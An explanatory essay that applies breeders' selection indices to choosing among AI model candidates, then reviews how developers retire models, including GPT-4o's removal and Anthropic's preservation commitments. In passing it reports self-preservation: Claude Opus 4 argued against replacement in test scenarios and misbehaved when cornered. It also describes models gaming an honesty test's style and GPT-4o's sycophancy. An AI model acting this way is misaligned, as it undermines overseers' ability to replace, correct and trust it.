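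A measure's weight in the index can differ greatly from the value placed on it, as an example from van der Werf shows. A breeder measures body weight and feed intake in cattle, and wants heavier animals but places no value on how much they eat. The best index is 0.38 × body weight + 0.69 × feed intake. Feed intake gets a positive weight because cattle that eat more tend to carry genes for growth, so it helps predict the trait the breeder values.

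If each extra kilogram of feed a day costs four times what a kilogram of body weight is worth, the index becomes 0.331 × weight − 0.218 × feed intake. With a selection intensity of 1, the next generation still eats 0.28 kg more a day, because growth and appetite share so many genes that selecting for weight raises feed intake despite the penalty. Similarly, a developer that subtracts points for flattery may not get a next model that flatters less.

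### An example with preference and honesty

In an invented case, measure 1 is how often users prefer a candidate's answers, and measure 2 is its score on an honesty test. Both are in standard deviations, so each has a variance of 1. The matrices are

P = [1, −0.3; −0.3, 1] and G = [0.5, −0.3; −0.3, 0.4]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The diagonal of G means that half of the variation in preference scores is real, and 40% of the variation in honesty scores. The two covariances are equal because the errors in the two tests are unrelated, so any link between the scores must come from the candidates themselves. The link is negative, meaning that users tend to prefer the less honest candidates.

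If honesty is worth twice as much as preference, then a = (1, 2), and the equations are

b₁ − 0.3b₂ = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1

−0.3b₁ + b₂ = −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5

The first equation gives b₁ = 0.3b₂ − 0.1. Substituting this into the second gives 0.91b₂ = 0.47, so b₂ is about 0.52 and b₁ is about 0.05. The preference score therefore has almost no effect on the decision, even though the developer cares whether users like the model.

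| Value of preference and honesty | Weight on preference | Weight on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.14 | 0.86 |

In the last row, a higher preference score counts against a candidate. Suppose two candidates both score 1 on honesty, but one scores 0 on preference and the other scores 2. The second candidate's expected true preference is 0.90 higher. Its expected true honesty is 0.40 lower, because the honesty test is noisy and a high preference score suggests that luck contributed to the good honesty score. If honesty is worth three times as much as preference, the loss in honesty counts as 1.19, which is more than the gain in preference. The weight on preference turns negative once the developer values honesty more than about 2.3 times as highly.

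A rule that gives popularity a negative weight would be hard to defend inside a company, and the developer doesn't need it. If the developer sets that weight to zero and picks the most honest of ten candidates, the gain is 1.39 instead of 1.40.

For the best of ten candidates, selection intensity is 1.54. With honesty worth twice as much as preference, different rules change the true qualities by these amounts on average, compared with picking a candidate at random:

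| Rule | Preference | Honesty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest preference score | +0.77 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Reject below-average honesty scores, then take the highest preference score | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| Add the scores with weights 1 and 2 | −0.08 | +0.40 | +0.71 |
| Highest honesty score | −0.46 | +0.62 | +0.77 |
| Selection index | −0.39 | +0.58 | +0.77 |

A developer that chose models by preference score alone would do worse than one that chose at random, and a more precise score would make the loss larger.

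In this case, the table shows that the index does hardly any better than the honesty score alone, and only 9% better than using the values as weights, which breeders call a *base index*. A developer could get most of the benefit by measuring both qualities and writing down what each is worth, without estimating any covariances. The index is also limited by the accuracy of the tests. If the developer could see the true qualities, choosing the best of ten candidates would gain 1.46, nearly twice as much as using the index.

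The index also selects a model that users like less than the average candidate. This follows from the values assigned to honesty and user preference, and a company that would refuse to release such a model does not value honesty twice as much as preference. Working through the formula at least reveals this disagreement before the launch.

### Holding one quality fixed

Some developers may not want to trade honesty for anything. Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959) derived the first *restricted index*, which holds the expected change in one trait at zero while improving the others as much as possible. Duck breeders in Taiwan used such an index to get more eggs with stronger shells while keeping egg weight and body weight constant.

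The restriction requires the index to have zero covariance with the true quality. In the example, this means −0.3b₁ + 0.4b₂ = 0, so b₂ must be three quarters of b₁. The best of ten candidates then gains 0.40 in preference and, on average, nothing in honesty.

A restricted index resembles a launch gate but protects users less, because it does not reject any candidate for low honesty. It only makes honesty irrelevant to which candidate wins, so the winner's true honesty is like that of a candidate drawn at random. In the example, about one winner in five would be at least half a standard deviation less honest than the average candidate. A breeder who selects hundreds of ducks can accept this because the good and bad ones average out, but a developer who releases one model to everyone has no other winners to offset a bad one.

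Gates have a different weakness, which is that they treat a candidate that barely passes the same as one that passes easily, and the developer then picks among them by other scores. In the table, choosing the most popular candidate that passed the gate gained about half as much value as using the index. This suggests using gates to reject candidates with faults that no strength should excuse, and an index to rank the rest.

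The *multiplicative index*, which Elston proposed in 1963, builds minimum standards into the score. The breeder subtracts the minimum from each score and multiplies the results. If the minimum is 50 on both of two tests, a candidate with 90 and 51 gets 40 × 1 = 40, and one with 70 and 70 gets 20 × 20 = 400. A candidate close to any minimum therefore ranks low. The developer has to discard candidates that fall below a minimum first, because two negative differences would multiply to a positive number.

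Breeders who can't agree on how to value each trait can instead choose the gains they want and calculate the weights from those. Beavis and colleagues call this a *desired gain index*. If an AI developer wants equal gains in preference and honesty, the weights must be in the ratio 7 to 8, and the best of ten candidates gains 0.19 in each.

Both methods implicitly put a value on honesty, even though "no change" and "equal gains" may sound neutral. Holding honesty fixed gives the same ranking as an ordinary index that values honesty at 1.03 times preference, and asking for equal gains implies a value of about 1.20 times preference. Someone who believes honesty is worth twice as much as preference should object to both methods.

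### The overall evaluation criterion

Companies that run many online experiments use a similar index. In their book on such experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend that a company agree in advance on an *overall evaluation criterion*, a measure of success that it can calculate during a test and expects to predict long-term results. This criterion is often a weighted sum of several metrics.

For example, Amazon used to judge its marketing emails by the revenue from people who clicked on them. This measure rewarded sending more email because it ignored customers who got annoyed and unsubscribed. When Amazon subtracted the estimated loss from each unsubscription, more than half of its email campaigns turned out to do harm.

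Another example comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A bug that made the search results worse raised searches per user by more than 10% and advertising revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better by comparison. To fix a criterion like that, Bing's managers needed to reverse the sign of the weight on searches, not just change its size, and count how often people came back. The number of messages in a chatbot conversation can mislead a developer in the same way.

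The main difference from a selection index is that companies usually apply the values directly to the measured scores, as in a base index. This is reasonable if every metric comes from an A/B test on millions of users, because random error is then small. P and G are almost the same, so the formula b = P⁻¹Ga gives weights almost equal to the values. It works less well for a developer that adds a precisely measured return rate to a noisy score from a few hundred honesty prompts, because it ignores the difference in reliability.

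A company should set the weights before it sees the results, as it should choose the main metric of an A/B test in advance. Otherwise, managers can pick weights that justify almost any candidate. Suppose one candidate scores 2 on preference and −1 on honesty, while another scores 0 and 0.5. The first wins if the two measures have equal weight, but the second wins if honesty has twice the weight of preference.

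### Where the analogy with breeding fails

Breeders estimate P and G from very large numbers of animals. Ma and colleagues, for example, had genetic data on 294,079 recent cows. If a developer measures a correlation of −0.3 between preference and honesty across ten candidates, the 95% interval runs from about −0.78 to +0.41, so the developer can't be sure that the two conflict. Narrowing the interval to about plus or minus 0.1 would take more than 300 candidates. Testing the same ten on more questions would reduce the error in each score, but the developer would still have only ten models to compare. It could add candidates from earlier releases if it believes they resemble the current ones.

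This problem is less serious than it sounds. If the two qualities were unrelated, the correct weights in the example would be 0.5 and 0.8 instead of 0.05 and 0.52. A developer that used 0.5 and 0.8 when the qualities were correlated as in the example would lose 14% of the possible gain, and one that made the opposite mistake would lose 10%.

Disagreement about values does much more damage. Suppose honesty is worth twice as much as preference, but the developer values them equally. The candidate its index ranks first out of ten gains 0.37, less than half of the possible 0.77. Van der Werf explains that the best direction of change is much more sensitive to the values when traits conflict, and developers use an index because their measures conflict.

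Dairy breeders have an easier time than AI developers because milk, feed and veterinary care have market prices, while a point of honesty does not. When those prices changed, the 2025 revision of Net Merit gave more weight to butterfat and less to protein, but the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.992 among young Holstein bulls, according to CDCB's *Introducing Net Merit 2025* (2025). In the example, the index that values preference and honesty equally has a correlation of 0.48 with the one that counts honesty double. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the Net Merit revision was a smaller change than doubling a value.

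The breeders use different weights for different kinds of herd. CDCB's *Lifetime Merit Indexes* lists four versions, including one for herds that sell milk for cheese and one for herds that graze. A developer could also use different weights for a coding tool and a companion app. Within a single product, it could calculate which candidate wins as the weight on honesty varies from one to three times the weight on preference. If the same candidate always wins, managers don't need to agree on an exact weight within that range for this release. If the winner changes, they know that their choice of weight determines which candidate wins.

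Scores in standard deviations also mean something different in each batch. In *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, VanRaden, Toghiani and colleagues (2025) calculate each trait's share of the emphasis from the spread among young bulls born in 2024, and warn that the shares differ for older animals. If the next ten candidates hardly differ in honesty, one standard deviation is a small difference in behaviour and should count for less. Developers can avoid this problem by setting values per percentage point of dishonest answers, then converting them to values per standard deviation for each batch.

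Harm is also nonlinear, whereas an index treats each extra point of flattery as equally bad. If harm grows with the square of the flattery rate, a rise from 2% to 6% makes it nine times as large, and each extra point does three times as much damage at 6% as at 2%. An index with weights suited to candidates near 2% would badly underestimate the harm from one at 6%. Breeders also face nonlinear profit functions, and van der Werf notes that they often look at the resulting changes as well as the values. For a developer, the greater worry is a rare and severe harm, such as help with a weapon. No gain in popularity should offset such a harm, so it belongs in a gate rather than the index.

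The most important difference is that a breeder can eventually check an estimate of a bull's breeding value. The value can't be observed directly, but it can be inferred from his daughters' milk. Van der Werf calculates that the average of 1,000 offspring has a correlation of at least 0.98 with a bull's true value, even for a trait with a heritability of only 0.1. A developer can ask a candidate 100,000 honesty questions and measure its score on that kind of question almost perfectly, but still not know whether it is honest with a user who is planning to leave a job. If part of the honesty score comes from a cautious tone, the index will reward the tone, just as Arena votes can reward style.

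A developer's training teams can adapt their models to an index, just as they can to a launch gate, whereas bulls do not change when a breeder publishes one. In the example, a variant that learned the style of the honesty test and scored one standard deviation higher, without being more honest, would gain 0.52 on the index, as much as it would for scoring nine standard deviations higher on preference. The measures with the largest weights are most worth gaming, so an index with well-chosen weights can go wrong faster than a crude one.

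Estimates of P and G from earlier batches then no longer apply, because they describe candidates built before teams were trying to raise their index scores. As with a repaired model, the developer can detect the problem with a test the training teams have not seen. If the winners' index scores rise from one release to the next while their scores on that test stay flat, the developer should stop trusting the old weights.

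## Retiring and restoring released models

Developers usually withdraw an old model when they release a new one, mainly because of cost. For a model to answer quickly, the developer has to keep its weights loaded on expensive chips, even when few people are using it. Suppose one copy of a model occupies eight chips and can serve 1,000 people at once. If only ten people use it, each person costs 100 times as much to serve as they would at full capacity. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer.

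Developers also withdraw models for safety or legal reasons. OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because of how the model behaved. When it later retired GPT-4o, it was facing several lawsuits over the model but did not give them as a reason. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By December, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed it as active.

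### What retirement removes

A developer can remove a model from its chat product, end access through its API, or do both at different times. When OpenAI removes a model from ChatGPT, existing conversations continue with a newer one. Ending API access is more disruptive because requests to the model then fail, which breaks any software that still depends on it. When OpenAI shuts down a model, the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it shut down too.

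OpenAI can also replace a model for part of a conversation. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked.

The name "GPT-4o" covers several versions, which OpenAI did not retire all at once. The API offers dated *snapshots*, which stay fixed, and it used to offer chatgpt-4o-latest, which changed along with the version in ChatGPT. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to issue that month's improvements as a dated snapshot, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI never did. The March version was GG, which OpenAI restored after the April rollback. After OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, the newest GPT-4o snapshot available to developers was from November 2024.

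Caswell (2026) writes in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement "almost never means completely deleting the model". Storing a model costs far less than running it for users. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, and OpenAI had it write its own eulogy at the launch. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) explains that OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu by having GPT-5 decide how to handle each prompt.

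Users protested immediately. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. By August 12 all paying users could select it. Altman wrote, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now had the improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. OpenAI said business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom chatbots until April 3.

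Fortune estimated that 0.1% of users was about 100,000 people. Campaigners objected that free users could not choose GPT-4o and that paying users had to switch back to it manually. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. That share is a fairer measure of demand, but it is still small.

The #keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI retired the model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that a petition had 23,930 signatures by October 11. On February 28, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. The campaigners first asked for the model back, then for its weights, and finally for a promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded.

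### Why people wanted it back

Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and had a language model classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two categories.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), human readers classified 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning.

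Lai also found signs that being denied a choice turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Of 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 16 (52%) also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Thirty-one posts are too few to establish this, and people who write "forced" may already be inclined to talk about rights. Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post, so they cannot show how common such attachment is.

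### How attachment can shape the next model

A developer that removes a model users are attached to loses subscriptions and goodwill. It can limit the damage by keeping the model longer or by giving its successor a similar manner. Either choice makes the traits that users became attached to more likely to persist. Users' feelings therefore affect which traits are kept, and copying the model's manner passes those traits to the next model. This meets the conditions for selection from the first section, which do not require the model to want to survive.

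OpenAI's statements support the part about copying. Days after the protest, Altman said an update would make GPT-5 warmer "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. OpenAI later wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their settings for warmth. A week before announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default.

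However, OpenAI was also trying to increase daily use in the same months, so it might have made its models warmer even if nobody had missed GPT-4o. OpenAI also seems to have copied GPT-4o's warmth without all of its flattery, since GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company removed it from ChatGPT.

The evidence that users' attachment keeps the model itself in service is weaker. The protest kept GPT-4o available for six more months, but OpenAI then retired it while the campaign was at its height. OpenAI also removed and restored GPT-4.5 and o3 in August 2025. It kept them in ChatGPT until June and August 2026 respectively, although neither had a comparable campaign and Altman had said that GPT-4.5 "costs a lot of GPUs". If attachment were the main influence on how long models last, GPT-4o should have stayed available longer than either.

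Users' attachment to GPT-4o may even have counted against keeping it. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it "dies soon". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. But OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, which had attracted no such criticism, on the same day, so a routine retirement of older models could also explain the timing.

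People may also become attached to whichever model they have used longest. Protests would then favour familiar models, whether or not they were warm. Claude Opus 3 is some evidence against this, because it has devoted users even though far fewer people ever used it.

A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly giving new users a warm or a neutral variant for several months, then moving everyone to the same successor. If both groups objected equally to the change, warmth would not be the cause. If people comparing unlabelled answers found GPT-5.2 no more similar in manner to GPT-4o than the original GPT-5 was, that would be evidence against the claim about copying.

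### Anthropic's promises to retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily in-house. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, though the company did not commit to acting on them.

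Anthropic gave four reasons for making retirement less final. Some users value particular models, and researchers can't study a model once it is gone. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to use ethical means to argue against being replaced, but it misbehaved when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will have less cause to resist retirement if it is less final.

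The first interview was a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were mostly neutral about its retirement. The answers included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss the model, and Anthropic provided both.

Anthropic did much more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and developers can apply for access. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but do not edit. It kept Opus 3 available partly because many users and employees loved it. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for later models, and it retired seven more models on its API by the end of November.

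The Decoder complained in a headline that Anthropic can't stop humanizing its models. The interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic admits that the answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. Opus 3 said it would like to share its reflections, but the idea of a blog came from Anthropic. A model that learned from human writing could also produce a moving farewell without having any feelings about its retirement.

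Other critics think developers do far too little. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, writes for Anima Labs, a research group that strongly objects to current practice. The group's data suggest that older Claude models are more averse to retirement than newer ones. Starlight suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that the company trained them to respond more calmly, which it has described as part of the solution. Interviews alone can't distinguish these explanations, since both would produce calm answers.

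Keeping a retired model's weights is worthwhile even if one rejects the argument about welfare. Storing them costs little, and researchers can use them to check old findings or investigate a fault that nobody noticed while the model was in use.

### How much notice developers give

The rules for retiring models are much clearer for API customers than for chatbot users. The table shows the rules as of late 2026, taken from Anthropic's and OpenAI's deprecation pages.

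| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialized and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Stated exceptions | Safety or compliance | None |
| Earliest retirement date for active models | Not listed | Usually a year after release |
| Recent cases | 6 months for GPT-5, 3 months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 60 to 62 days for each retirement announced in 2026 |
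| Access afterwards | Dedicated capacity for some customers | Opus 3 on request |

Anthropic now gives less notice than it did in 2025, when it gave about six months for Claude 2 and Opus 3. OpenAI's minimum notice period is longer than Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not seem to have kept to it. On October 14, 2026, it announced that the last two GPT-4o text snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027, and it gave no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was "without required notice". Others there asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until the model had a "genuine behavioral replacement", or to keep its old synthetic voices because people knew them.

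Cloud companies that resell models set their own retirement dates. Microsoft retired some GPT-4o deployments on March 31, 2026, months before OpenAI shut down the same versions. A customer therefore has to check the schedule of the company that runs the model.

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users no notice before retiring some models, 15 days for GPT-4o in 2026, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. VentureBeat reported that developers using chatgpt-4o-latest got about three months. Businesses need time to test a replacement, and so do people who rely on a model for their work or spend their evenings with it. Giving users of chat products at least 90 days' notice for every model would cost OpenAI little more than it did for o3.

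### Weights that nobody can recall

On August 5, 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI published the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It can't retire those in the same way, because anyone who has the files can run them on their own computer without contacting OpenAI, and can copy them, fine-tune them or merge them with other models. A licence may give a company grounds to sue people who keep using a retired model, but the company has to find them first.

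Campaigners for GPT-4o want this permanence. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under an open licence. The coalition argued that OpenAI's August 2024 safety report had rated GPT-4o a low risk for hacking, biological threats and acting autonomously.

Those ratings do not address the main objection, because they predate the March 2025 version and did not measure whether the model flatters people or makes them dependent. That version, GG, was one of those Altman had called too sycophantic. If OpenAI published it and then found that it was harming people, the company could not roll it back or move users in distress to a safer model.

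Deleting a model's weights would end any chance of studying it or bringing it back. The coalition's fallback request is a public promise not to delete them, which seems easy to grant because storing the weights keeps both options open.
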